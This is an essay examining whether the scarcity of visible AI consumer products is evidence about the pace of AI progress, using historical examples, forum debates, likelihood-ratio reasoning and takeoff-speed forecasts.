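# "Where's all the AI?": missing consumer software as evidence about the pace of AI progress

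## What people mean when they ask where the AI is

"Where's all the AI?" is an informal objection to forecasts of fast progress in artificial intelligence. The people who raise it look at the phones, speakers and programs they use every day, find little that seems intelligent, and conclude that AI must be further off than enthusiasts believe. People raised this objection before today's chatbots existed and still raise it now, though the wording keeps changing.

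Alex Altair, who admired AI research, gave one of the clearest statements of the question in April 2022, when he asked an internet forum whose members follow AI closely where the products were. He wrote that the lack of products had not surprised him five years earlier, because he thought most jobs in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples) were data cleaning and simple statistics, and he could easily imagine that the flashy results were fragile. But AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, had impressed him immensely, as had more later systems than he could keep track of. He felt sure that such general abilities must be worth a great deal of money, so the lack of products now puzzled him.

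Altair listed some products he would have expected by then: playlists of machine-made music, a tool that summarises papers or laws on demand, brainstorming help for writers, a Photoshop full of AI tools, self-driving cars that anyone could use, much faster physics simulators, and a really different kind of web search. Several of these have since arrived. Even then, he acknowledged that many might technically exist, though not at the level he meant, and much of the later argument depends on that qualification.

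He then offered six possible explanations and asked for evidence on any of them:

1. The research results do not carry over to products without more research.
2. The models cost too much to run for anyone to make a profit.
3. Turning an invention into a popular, profitable product takes a really long time.
4. Regulation gets in the way, somehow.
5. AI firms are holding back on purpose.
6. The AI is already at work in the economy and people don't notice it.

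These explanations have very different consequences for a forecaster. If the results do not carry over to products, they were weaker than they looked, and anyone who forecasts from them should expect slower progress. Slow product development, regulation and corporate caution are all compatible with fast progress in research. Cost is somewhere in between, since a model that is too expensive this year may be cheap in two years. If products already contain AI that people don't notice, much of the apparent gap is not real. One person who replied, an employee of a large technology company, accepted four of the six explanations but rejected regulation and deliberate restraint, adding that big firms are slow for more ordinary reasons, such as the number of meetings.

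### Models, products and reliability

A model is the core of an AI system. It is a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted, example by example, until it turns inputs (such as a photo and a request) into useful outputs (the edited photo). A product is what a customer uses, and it combines a model with buttons and menus, a price, and customer support.

Slatton (2025), a daily user of chat models, ran into this difference when he wanted to shorten the hair in an old profile picture. He could not select the stray strands in the AI photo editor he tried, and the leftover strands probably spoiled the result. A crude test page for an image model did the job, so the model was capable enough, but Slatton could find no decent program for using it. He made his own in about two hours, with ChatGPT writing all of the roughly 500 lines of code, and was then more baffled that nobody was selling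 one.

Capability and reliability are also easy to confuse. Capability is what a model can do at its best, in a test or a demonstration, while reliability is how often it does the task correctly across repeated tries and ordinary variations. Suppose a phone takes down numbers by dictation and transcribes each digit correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all ten digits of a phone number right with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.90. A demonstration on stage needs only one correct call, but in regular use about one call in ten would go to the wrong number.

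The last distinction is between visible and embedded AI. Users of a visible AI product, such as a chatbot that explains a clause in a lease, can tell that it understands or does something earlier software could not. Embedded AI works inside a product without the user noticing. Spam filtering is an example, since people mostly think about it when it fails. This distinction was already part of the debate in the 2000s. Slashdot's *Whatever Happened To AI?* (2008) quoted the technology writer James Gaskin as saying that anyone who wanted self-aware, mobile machines had reason to be hugely disappointed, but that web search, film recommendations and telephone voice systems all relied on tools that came out of the attempt to build them.

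### Why products look like a check on forecasts

An AI forecast is a claim about what AI will be able to do and by when, ideally with a probability. The forecast at issue here, which we call the near-term claim, is that AI able to do most intellectual work will arrive within about ten years.

Bold forecasts about AI have a poor record. American Heritage (2001) recalled two of the best known. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, said the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". Around the same time Herbert Simon, another prominent computer scientist, predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

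Those forecasts at least gave a rough date. Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale and later at Northwestern University, used to tell reporters in the 1970s and 1980s that machines as smart as people would exist within his lifetime. In *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?*, Schank (2008) admitted that this had seemed a safe answer because "no one could ever tell me I was wrong". By then he was much older, thought the field was barely closer to building such machines, and had dropped the forecast.

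An outsider can't easily check a forecast like that. Judging the research takes training, and waiting to see whether the forecast comes true takes a decade or more. But anyone can try a product that is on sale today. It is natural to reason that if AI will do most office work in ten years, it should be doing some now, since firms that could sell such a product have a strong incentive to. Products also seem harder to fake than demonstrations, because the customer rather than the researcher chooses what to try.

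Slatton's essay contains one such check. In December 2023 he predicted that by the end of 2024 some service would turn a 100,000-word book into a good audiobook for less than $100. This was about as clear a test as these get, because it set a date, a price and a standard of quality. He was right about the price but wrong about the quality, because the synthetic voices had too little range of emotion and pace for hours of listening. Slatton did not conclude that the technology was missing. He pointed to AI podcast hosts with a much better sense of cadence and to a ChatGPT voice mode that could clone a speaker from a few seconds of sound, and he guessed that fear of bad press and copyright suits was keeping the product off the market. He called these guesses completely unsubstantiated, but the failure of his product forecast still left open whether the technology was capable enough.

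### Earlier versions of the question

People were asking where the AI was long before 2022, often with a film in mind. HAL 9000, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was supposed to become operational in January 1997. Garfinkel's *2001 Double Take* (1997) marked the date in *Wired* that month under the line "Has anyone seen HAL?" Lenat's *The Voice of the Turtle* writes up a talk called "Whatever Happened to AI?" that he gave to active and lapsed AI researchers in March 2006, and includes a top-ten list of things that had held the field back. Two years after that talk, in *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, Minsky told a symposium, "No program today can distinguish a dog from a cat," and added that researchers hide such limits to keep their investors.

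Minsky and Altair had different complaints. Minsky said that no program, whether a commercial product or a research project, could do what a four-year-old does. If true, that is direct evidence about capability. Altair could name programs that did astonishing things, and he wondered why so little of this had reached him as a customer. The gap between research and products became puzzling only once the research was good.

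*Where's the AI?* (Schank, 1991) has the title closest to the modern complaint, but it is about another subject. It describes how Schank showed sponsors a set of educational programs from his new institute at Northwestern. The sponsors were mostly impressed and acknowledged that they had never seen anything quite like them, but certain audiences kept asking which part was the AI. Their question differs from Altair's because they had working software in front of them and wanted to know where inside it the intelligence was.

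Schank attributed the confusion to four ideas of what AI is. Some people expected a magic bullet, a trick that would produce intelligence without further work. Business people expected an "inference engine", the component that applied hand-written rules in the expert systems of the 1980s. Others counted anything no machine had done before as AI, which Schank called the "gee whiz" view. Schank himself had argued that real AI must learn from experience, and he conceded that nobody had built any by this standard.

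On the "gee whiz" view, chess programs and optical character readers counted as AI as long as nobody was sure how to make them work, and stopped counting once they worked well enough for real users. Schank gave three reasons: the novelty wears off, people notice that the program doesn't model a human mind, and finishing it feels like ordinary software engineering, even to its programmers. Anyone who counts AI products by impression will tend to count too few, because successful products stop being seen as AI.

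Schank had also experienced a case of the gap that later puzzled Altair. In 1976 his students built SAM, a slow program that could summarise and answer questions about a few newspaper stories. Its faster 1978 successor, FRUMP, covered roughly fifty subjects and succeeded on about 75% of the stories within them. The branch of the US Defense Department that had paid for the work wanted to use it. Schank hired people to code in more knowledge, but after a year the program was only slightly more robust and the sponsor was annoyed. Customers eventually got ATRANS, which read only messages about international bank transfers. It took something like thirty man-years on top of the earlier research, and programmers who had joined Schank's company to do AI ended up working out abbreviations for bank names. A few years before the article, a Defense Department meeting had listed ATRANS as one of only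 three AI programs in actual use for defence.

That history supports Altair's guess that products take a long time. It also gives some support to the less flattering guess, since a program that failed on a quarter of the stories in its own subjects arguably needed more research, not just more polish. The thirty man-years should not be applied to the present, though, because Schank's programs contained only the knowledge people had typed into them, while modern models get most of theirs from training.

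### How the complaint changed after 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT about seven months after Altair wrote. After that, it was hard to claim seriously that there was no AI, and people complained instead about the lack of variety.

In 2025 a software engineer asked on the same forum why, three years after GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), the only app was still a chatbot. The engineer had looked for a book database that readers could search by meaning instead of by keyword, had found none readily available, and could not see why Amazon or Netflix would not want to offer one. Somebody answered that chatbots with a research mode already find books on request, but the engineer thought waiting five minutes for an answer was a poor substitute for browsing with filters that respond at once. So whether a product is "missing" depends quite a lot on who is looking for it. In *LLM Applications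 I Want To See*, Constantin describes an impression similar to the engineer's, formed by looking at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Almost all the effort there seemed to be going into general-purpose models that compete at answering general-purpose questions.

The third version appeared in September 2025 and concerns quantity. In a passage quoted in *The shovelware cometh* (Santo, 2026), the programmer Mike Judge asked where all the shovelware was, meaning low-effort software that developers turn out in bulk. If AI coding tools made programmers extraordinarily productive, he argued, "We should be seeing 10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", the online games shop. Within days, Searls (2025) objected in *I've got your shovelware right here* that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just when, in Searls's view, the tools had become any good. In March 2026, *So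 where are all the AI apps?* (Gallagher and Dimmendaal, 2026) returned to the question using data from the public archive of Python packages. A note added a month later reported that the number of new packages had nearly doubled in a year.

Judge's version tests a different claim, that coding tools make programmers faster now. A person could accept everything he wrote without holding any view about the next ten years. His version also has to assume, as the older ones did not, that the world wants more software, so people will make more of it once it gets cheaper to make. Gallagher and Dimmendaal state this assumption openly.

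People still ask the original question alongside the newer versions. In *Ask HN*, an April 2026 thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the user p-o could see that AI was helping individuals but asked where the apps were, since the software p-o used every day hadn't changed. Others now accept that there is plenty of new software but doubt that anyone wants it. They can cite figures like those in *Nearly half of the 19,000 games released on Steam this year* (Jacobs, 2025), where 9,327 of the year's new games had fewer than ten user reviews, though that count includes games made without AI.

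## The argument step by step, and how much an absence can show

Written out in full, the complaint about missing products has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Few visible AI products exist.
2. If AI were advancing fast, visible AI products would exist by now.
3. So AI is not advancing fast.

This is the argument from absence. It is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. ChatGPT made premise 1 plainly false, so people who still make the argument have narrowed it to products other than chatbots, or to changes in the programs they already used. Narrowing the argument makes premise 1 true again, or at least closer to true, but it weakens premise 2. It is fairly easy to believe that fast AI progress would have led to some new product by now, but much harder to believe that it would have led to a better banking app.

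Premise 2 also leaves out most of Altair's possible explanations. High running costs or slow product development, for instance, would also explain the missing consumer software without implying that the models are weak.

Most people who argue this way take premise 2 to mean that the products would *probably* exist by now, not that they certainly would. How far the absence of those products should change someone's beliefs then depends a lot on which belief is in question.

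### Three things the conclusion can mean

"AI is not advancing fast" has at least three readings:

- AI abilities are not rising fast. What models can do at their best is improving slowly.
- The near-term claim is false. AI able to do most intellectual work will not arrive within about ten years.
- Large economic effects are not close. AI will not soon do much to output, jobs or prices.

A person can consistently accept one of these and reject the others. Abilities might rise quickly and still stall well before AI can do most intellectual work. Or AI that can do most office work might arrive in eight years and take another twenty to spread.

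The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. It cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. Sarma and colleagues warn that rewording a question can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, but that is far too little to explain the 69-year gap. Anyone who takes the gap at face value should expect AI to be capable of work decades before it is used for that work, and can therefore learn very little about AI's abilities from missing products.

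In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former AI researcher, questioned the answers to an earlier survey. People had expected it to take about twice as long for most people to lose their jobs as for computers to be able to do nearly everything. "If computers can do everything cheaper, then they will, right?" he asked, and concluded that people answer abstract questions about the distant future carelessly. If he is right and use follows ability closely, missing products are better evidence about ability than the survey answers imply.

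Missing products are most useful as evidence against large economic effects, because such effects consist largely of people buying and using things. If nobody can buy a program that does an accountant's job, AI is unlikely to put many accountants out of work next year. Even here the inference can fail, because a bank or a warehouse could change a great deal by using software its customers never see.

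The missing consumer software is some evidence against the near-term claim. Its strength depends on how long before the finished technology one would expect useful early versions to appear.

Missing apps are weakest as evidence against the claim that AI abilities are rising, partly because better evidence is available. Someone who wants to know whether models are getting better at mathematics can test them on mathematics problems, and the state of the app store then adds very little. Altair was in roughly this position in 2022, when he had AlphaGo and its successors as direct evidence.

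### How far an absence should move a belief

An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when the rival is true. The likelihood ratio measures by how much: it is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. To apply it, write the starting belief as odds and multiply:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

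In an invented example, someone gives the near-term claim a 50% chance of being true, so the odds are 1 to 1. They think there is a 60% chance that visible AI products would still be missing today if the claim is true, and a 90% chance if it is false. They then find no such products. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.90, or 2/3, so the new odds are 2 to 3. Their probability for the claim falls from 50% to 2/5, or 40%.

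Counting cases gives the same answer. Imagine 200 possible worlds, with the claim true in 100 and false in the other 100. Products are missing in 60 of the worlds where it is true and 90 of the worlds where it is false. The claim is therefore true in 60 of the 150 worlds without products, or 40%.

If they had found products, their belief would have risen to 80%, because the claim is true in 40 of the remaining 50 worlds. That is a change of 30 points, compared with only 10 for finding none. Absence was the likelier outcome whether or not the claim was true (150 of the 200 worlds overall), and seeing an outcome that was likely anyway can't change a belief very much.

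The result depends almost entirely on how likely products were to have appeared already if the near-term claim is true. The table varies only that guess, holding the starting belief at 50% and the figure for the case where the claim is false at 90%.

| Chance that products would already have appeared, if the claim is true | Chance that they would still be missing | Belief after finding none |
|---|---|---|
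| 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 47% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

If products had only a 10% chance of appearing by now, finding none is no evidence, because it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. If they had a 90% chance, finding none is strong evidence against the claim. Two people can therefore agree about which products are on sale and still disagree about what the missing ones show. Their starting beliefs matter too. With the likelihood ratio of 2/3, a sceptic who starts at 10% ends at about 7%, and an enthusiast who starts at 90% ends at about 86%, so neither is likely to think the argument has settled the question.

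The chance in the left-hand column also changes over time. Products have more reason to exist one year before the forecast date than ten years before it, so an absence that meant little in 2016 could mean much more in 2025. (What large firms spend on AI changes these likelihoods as well.)

A long list of missing products is stronger evidence than a single one, but usually by much less than its length suggests. Altair's list had seven items. Applying the ratio of 2/3 once for each would lower belief in the near-term claim from 50% to less than 6%, but this is valid only if the absences are independent of each other once we know whether the claim is true. They clearly aren't, since a single cause could explain several of them. High running costs, for example, could hold back the writing assistant, the law summariser and the new kind of web search all at once.

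### The case that useful products come first

How likely products were to have appeared depends on how technologies develop, and Hanson's 2019 interview is one of the fullest statements of the view that useful things come early. He calls the issue "lumpiness", meaning whether progress comes in a few big jumps or many small steps. He argued that most innovation consists of many small advances. As evidence, he said that the most-cited academic papers receive only a modest share of all citations, and that this pattern is the same in every field, including mathematics. He also recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date from about 1800, in which the largest improvements account for a small part of the total gain. Big ideas do turn up, but they usually need many small matching ones before they work, which evens out the pace.

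Lumpiness determines how much warning people get. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one huge discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year is about 1 in 200, and the products on sale today are no evidence about that chance. If it depends on thousands of small advances, it will take about 200 years, give or take 10%, and people will see it coming. Hanson thought the second case was far more plausible. He expected human-level AI to take at least a century, perhaps several, and expected concrete signs of trouble to appear in time for people to deal with them.

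Hanson also explained why the excitement of the time didn't persuade him. He counted earlier AI booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, and said that in each of them people mainly pointed to demonstrations of things machines hadn't been able to do before. He conceded that AlphaGo was a jump, but said it was no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He mentioned a blog post which found that Go programs were on trend when their skill was plotted against computing power instead of date. The history of booms supports looking at products. If every boom had impressive demonstrations, a forecaster can't use them to identify the boom that ends in human-level AI, and needs some other sign.

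Hanson, an economist who expected plenty of warning, preferred to look for it in workplaces rather than in consumer products. He had been studying O*NET, a database in which people have rated about 800 kinds of US job for how automated they are, on a scale from one to five. About 25 fairly mundane variables predicted half of the variation between jobs, and this had hardly changed in twenty years. He suggested watching such data for a break in the trend, while admitting that most automation has nothing to do with AI research. The owner of a phone or a smart speaker would not see this kind of warning.

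The weak point in Hanson's case is his assumption that intelligence resembles industry, with most of its value spread over many specialised tools. He acknowledged that a single innovation which made a system dramatically better would change his mind. Language models partly fit his view, since building each generation took a great deal of unglamorous engineering. But the result is one model that translates, writes code and explains leases, which is a more general tool than his view would suggest. His timeline of a century or more also looks much less plausible now than it did in 2019.

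A more direct argument is that developers may need products to improve the AI. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* is a published conversation between Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Cotra summarises Narayanan's position as being that a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to be used in real conditions so that it can fail and learn from its failures. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. If this is right, a missing product leaves developers with less training data, which is a reason to expect slower progress. The argument works well for cars, but much less well for tasks where a computer can check the answer or a laboratory can try the AI out on its own staff.

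### Gradual progress without much warning

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, turned the idea of gradual change into a numerical forecast, which he debated in late 2021 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasons that extremely powerful AI will follow AI that is merely very powerful, which will already be worth a lot of money. World output now grows by about 3% a year and so takes more than twenty years to double, which means a four-year doubling would be obvious.

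This sounds like strong support for premise 2, but four years is not much warning when the forecast covers ten. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that it is hard to draw a plausible picture in which AI shows up in economic output well before it becomes superintelligent. A reply on the same page defends Christiano's forecast with a simple model. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. Holding human output at 1, the numbers around the year when the two are equal look like this:

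| Years from equality | AI output | AI share of the total | Growth of the total over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.012 | 1% | 1% |
| −3 | 0.037 | 4% | 2% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 10% | 7% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 25% | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 3 | 75% | 100% |

In the four years before AI output equals human output, total output nearly doubles, or more than doubles once ordinary human growth is added. It then doubles again in one year, so Christiano's forecast comes true. But at the start of those four years, AI accounts for only about 1% of output. If the table is extended back to ten years before equality, AI output is 1/59,049 of human output. In a $100 trillion economy, that is about $1.7 billion a year, which most consumers would never notice.

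The figure depends heavily on the growth rate. If AI output doubled each year instead of tripling, it would be about $98 billion ten years before equality, which people probably would notice. Still, the model shows that change can be gradual and still produce little to see for a long time. A person can agree with Hanson and Christiano that useful AI comes before powerful AI, but think it comes only a few years before.

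*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a more detailed model with a similar lesson. Tom Davidson estimates that going from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can do all of them will take about three years. The essay compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. Suppose the near-term claim comes true in its tenth year, and AI that can do every job arrives at the same time. On Davidson's estimate, AI that can do 20% of jobs would arrive around the seventh year. Even then, products that do those jobs might not be on sale, because the estimate is about what AI is able to do.

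### The case that they need not come first

Yudkowsky objects more fundamentally, denying that large economic effects have to come first. In the 2019 interview, Hanson described an early version of Yudkowsky's view, in which powerful AI appears very quickly in one place and is soon beyond anyone's influence. Hanson didn't rule this out, but he thought Yudkowsky and others overestimated its probability, and he believed many people had since moved away from the view.

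If Yudkowsky is right, missing products should hardly change anyone's estimate of when powerful AI will arrive, because they would be missing whether it was five years away or fifty. By the same reasoning, products are no more likely to arrive if powerful AI is near, though people who like the view don't always accept this. Someone who dismissed the missing products in 2020 on these grounds can't then treat the commercial success of chatbots as confirmation that powerful AI is near. They can still cite what chatbots can do, but a laboratory test would have supplied that evidence of ability without any sales.

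A reader can give some weight to both Christiano's view and Yudkowsky's, as Christiano himself did when he put the chance of a fast (sudden) takeoff at about one in three. Two more invented numbers connect this to the earlier example. Suppose that, if the near-term claim is true, products had a 55% chance of appearing by now under gradual change and a 10% chance under sudden change. The probability that they are still missing is then 2/3 × 0.45 + 1/3 × 0.90, which is 0.60. If the chance of sudden change is one half instead, that probability rises to about 0.68, and belief in the near-term claim falls from 50% to 43% rather than to 40%. On these numbers, a fairly serious disagreement about the nature of AI progress changes the final belief by only three percentage points.

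### What three forecasters made of the slow products

In November 2023, three people debated in writing for three hours about when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Habryka moderated the discussion and summarised it in *AI Timelines*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch gave 40.

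Erdil had by far the longest forecast, but the lack of products was not his main reason for it. He distrusted arguments with wild conclusions, and he was struck by odd failures, such as reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could not play noughts and crosses properly. When Habryka asked whether he was relying on the market's apparent disbelief in near-term AI, Erdil said he wouldn't put much weight on it, because it is hard to tell what prices would look like if investors did believe. He also expected that even perfect software copies of a productive worker would take a few years, and maybe a decade, to transform the economy, since people wouldn't start using them straight away. Someone who expects lags that long can't infer much from missing products, even if they are sceptical about AI.

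Cotra was the one who used this argument. She had been surprised for several years by the lack of good products built on language models, and said that products in 2023 were roughly as good as she had naively expected them to be in 2021. She concluded that making things work in practice is a huge pain, which supported her existing view that change would be fairly continuous. She also became warier of assuming that impressive lab results would turn into economic value. In this modest version of the argument, a two-year delay in products lent some support to a longer forecast, alongside technical worries about how well models learn new things and handle strange inputs.

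Kokotajlo admitted that he had been wrong to assume at least one lab would pursue the fastest route with enthusiasm. He blamed the planning fallacy (the habit of underestimating how long projects take) and too much faith in efficient markets. But he thought this pushed his forecast back by a few years, not decades, and he disagreed with Cotra about the slow products. He thought they were slow because fixing flaws and finding customers takes a lot of tedious effort, not because the systems were incapable. He bet that if AI progress stopped that day and people went on building applications, AI would still produce far more economic value in 2030 than in 2023. At first he said orders of magnitude more, but when challenged he accepted that a hundredfold increase was more like the upper limit.

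He then made the most important argument against premise 2, that AI companies will use AI engineers much sooner than the general economy will. A consumer product has to work for people who don't understand its faults, but a lab can give a clumsy tool to its own engineers, who know when to distrust it and have good reason to put up with it. Kokotajlo, who was on a research team, thought OpenAI's work could go about ten times faster with AI engineers of the kind he had in mind. If those AI engineers help build better AI, progress could speed up sharply while consumer software stays the same.

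Cotra agreed that this was the strongest candidate for dramatic effects soon, but she doubted the factor of ten. Even if a system appeared to do an engineer's job, people would still need time to fit it into their work and change the work to suit it, so labs would face some of the friction that delays consumer products. This seems a fair objection to Kokotajlo's figure, but the friction only shortens labs' head start over consumers and doesn't remove it.

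The evidence is then inside a handful of companies, where outsiders have difficulty seeing it. Sarma and colleagues say that how much AI speeds up AI research is the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They recommend that labs measure it themselves, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signals would be far less reliable. Consumer products are a very indirect signal.

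In later comments under *AI Timelines*, a commenter looking back on 2024 applied the argument to a specific product. The commenter had expected an assistant that could book flights, reserve restaurants and do simple shopping before AI could manage programming tasks that take a person an hour, but the programming came first. The commenter wrote to Kokotajlo that the missing assistants were "at least some evidence for longer timelines", and that the question was how strongly each of them had believed beforehand that superintelligence by 2027 would require useful assistants in 2024. Many people strongly believe this, Kokotajlo hardly believed it at all, and the commenter was somewhere in between.

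That reasoning matches the left-hand column of the likelihood table. The commenter also took into account that AI had improved on benchmarks about twice as fast as expected. If the assistants had appeared too, the commenter's forecast would have matched Kokotajlo's. The commenter still shortened the forecast, but by less because the assistants were missing, which seems about the right weight to give their absence.

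### October 2026 as a test case

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from theoretical computer science, is a hard test for premise 2. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which starts with a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition involves up to three variables and has a form such as "A is true or B is false or C is true." The task is to find out whether any assignment of values meets all the conditions. With n variables there are 2^n possible assignments, so each extra variable doubles the work of trying them all. Cleverer methods reduce the doubling to a smaller factor, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi hypothesized that no method can avoid exponential growth altogether.

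AI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced refutations on 26 October, according to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026). Two days later, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered OpenAI's proof on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, in a post titled "The Exponential Time Refutation". Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log(n)), where the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

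The improvement is too slight to be useful in a product. The square root of log(n) reaches 10 only when n is about 10^43. Voss reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every assignment only when there are more than 10^10000 variables. Nobody will ever write down a puzzle that large, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

Many household devices had meanwhile changed little. p-o's complaint in April that everyday software was the same as before would still have seemed fair to plenty of people with a smart speaker or a washing machine. Anyone judging AI by those devices would have concluded that its abilities were rising slowly, just as it was overturning a 27-year-old conjecture central to its field. The strict form of premise 2 is therefore false as a claim about abilities, because they can improve quickly without changing the things a particular person owns.

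The softer form, with "probably" in it, is partly right. Chatbots and coding agents were in wide use well before October 2026, so useful products came before the most striking results, much as Hanson and Christiano would have predicted. The person watching the washing machine was wrong mainly because a washing machine is a poor place to look for AI.

The result is weaker evidence about the near-term claim than it may seem. A proof is unusually easy to check, so a model can fail many times and need only one success, while an AI bookkeeper has to be right nearly every time, often with nobody checking. The refutation also has no bearing on large economic effects, because its algorithm is useless in practice, so a sceptic who meant only that AI would not soon transform the economy could accept the proof and still hold that view.

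## First explanation: the AI is there but users do not notice it

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, answered Altair's question in April 2022 with "I deny the premise." He argued that the AI was there and that firms such as Google and Apple talked about it a great deal, but "you're just not paying attention to the water in which you swim". By AI he meant deep learning, a kind of machine learning that trains networks with many layers of adjustable numbers and was used to build AlphaGo.

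If "AI products" includes every product that contains AI, Gwern's answer implies that premise 1 of the argument from absence is false. Strictly, though, premise 1 is only about visible AI products, so embedded AI can't refute it. His answer then counts against premise 2, because AI could advance fast while being used mostly where customers don't see it.

### One phone, feature by feature

Gwern told Altair to take out his phone, and listed features in which he thought deep learning had a part. The phone unlocks when its camera recognises the owner's face, and the camera software cleans up each photo before the owner sees it. Other programs turn speech into text, translate foreign web pages and filter out spam, and recommendation systems choose which videos, apps and news stories to show. Google Maps changes a route when a model of the road network predicts a jam. Gwern thought deep learning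 also had a part in the design of the phone's chips, the advertisements that pay for free services, and the cooling of the data centres that run them.

One commenter thought Gwern's conclusion was probably right but found many of the examples exaggerated, and went through them one at a time. For the seven features above, the critic's verdicts were roughly these:

| Feature | How much deep learning does, according to the critic |
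|---|---|
| Unlocking by face | Probably a lot |
| Camera | Less than Gwern implied, since the core tricks don't use it |
| Transcription | A lot |
| Translation | A lot |
| Spam filtering | Little, since older filters already worked |
| Recommendations | Some, as one part of a larger system |
| Traffic forecasts | Probably little |

The critic suspected that engineers sometimes added a neural network mainly so they could tell a manager that the product used deep learning. The critic acknowledged that much of this was guesswork, but Gwern hadn't given measurements for these features either.

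The employee of a large technology company who had accepted four of Altair's six explanations wrote that large language models often improved on well-trained older methods of recommendation, ranking and classification by only 1 or 2 percent, which was still worth a lot of revenue. If an online shop sells $50 billion of goods a year and better recommendations raise that by 1 percent, it sells another $500 million, while a customer who used to buy 100 things now buys 101. Hardly any customer would notice, but the shop would have good reason to keep the system.

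Gwern made the point more generally, arguing that if deep learning were improving online services and smartphones throughout, the world would look like ours. That is a fair defence against Altair, but it does little to show that deep learning is behind the improvements. As another commenter suggested, most of them could come from ordinary engineering, with firms giving deep learning the credit. What a phone owner sees is about equally likely in either case, so it can't support either view.

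Better evidence has to come from inside the firms. Gwern cited a $130 million order of Nvidia chips that Google could justify on business grounds in about 2014, when deep learning was mostly useful for images. The size of the order suggests that Google expected deep learning to be profitable, but it doesn't show how much of the technology industry's later growth came from deep learning. A commenter pointed out that cloud computing, mobile devices and cheaper computing power also contributed over the same years.

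### New goods and better old ones

Altair had expected something bigger, even if every feature on the phone depended on deep learning. One person defended him, arguing that the new value didn't seem to match the scale of the research. Recommendations felt no better than they had ten years earlier, and predictive text was annoying. Speech recognition had improved, but not dramatically.

One commenter objected that speech recognition had been completely unusable twelve years before. Altair's defender agreed, and explained that they had been counting from 2015, when it first became worth using, because the research Altair mentioned came later. They said speech recognition had probably improved since 2015, but so gradually that they hadn't noticed. A third commenter believed that Google, at least, was already using deep learning for speech by 2015. If so, Altair's defender had started counting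 just after one of the improvements they were looking for.

One commenter objected that Altair had listed final goods, which people buy to use themselves, while Gwern had mostly listed intermediate goods, which firms use up in making or selling something else. For example, a phone is a final good, and the glass a manufacturer buys for its screen is an intermediate good. The commenter thought that deep learning had yet to introduce "a whole new aisle of product types" at Target, the American retailer.

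Advertising shows the difference between intermediate and final goods. Suppose a deep-learning system helps a shoe company find people who want running shoes, halving what it spends to find each customer. The advertisement is an intermediate good and the shoes are the final good. The runner may get slightly cheaper shoes and the company may make a larger profit, but nobody has bought anything that looks like AI.

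Gwern replied that many of his examples were final goods. Someone who pastes foreign text into Google Translate and reads the result is the end user, and deep learning had made that existing product much better. He recalled that when Google Translate switched to neural networks in the mid-2010s, the improvement was so large that attentive users noticed it before Google announced it. Other users had little reason to notice, because some had started using the service after the switch, while others forgot how bad it had been or took it for granted that everything gets 2% better each year. Quality that rises by 2% a year is about 22% higher after ten years, but no single year's change stands out. GDP would not show much of this improvement either, because Google Translate is free to its users.

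This explains well why people undercount improvements, but it only partly answers Altair's question. Gwern agreed that it was fair to ask why there were no completely new, valuable products that were obviously deep learning. The reasons he gave for their absence included scarce chips, cautious companies, and systems that were improving quickly but were not yet good enough for anyone to bother using.

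### The AI effect

People can also notice a product and not count it as AI. The "AI effect" is the habit of no longer calling a technique AI once it works, and Schank's "gee whiz" view was one description of it. Writers often credit John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", with the remark "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore".

That credit is doubtful. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, found no attribution of the saying to McCarthy until October 2011, after his death. The earliest version O'Toole found is from 1971, when Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported his colleague Bertram Raphael's suggestion that AI was just a label for the problems that nobody could yet get a computer to solve properly. Rapaport, in *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"*, gives the page reference and adds that, by this definition, problems are no longer AI once we know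 how to solve them.

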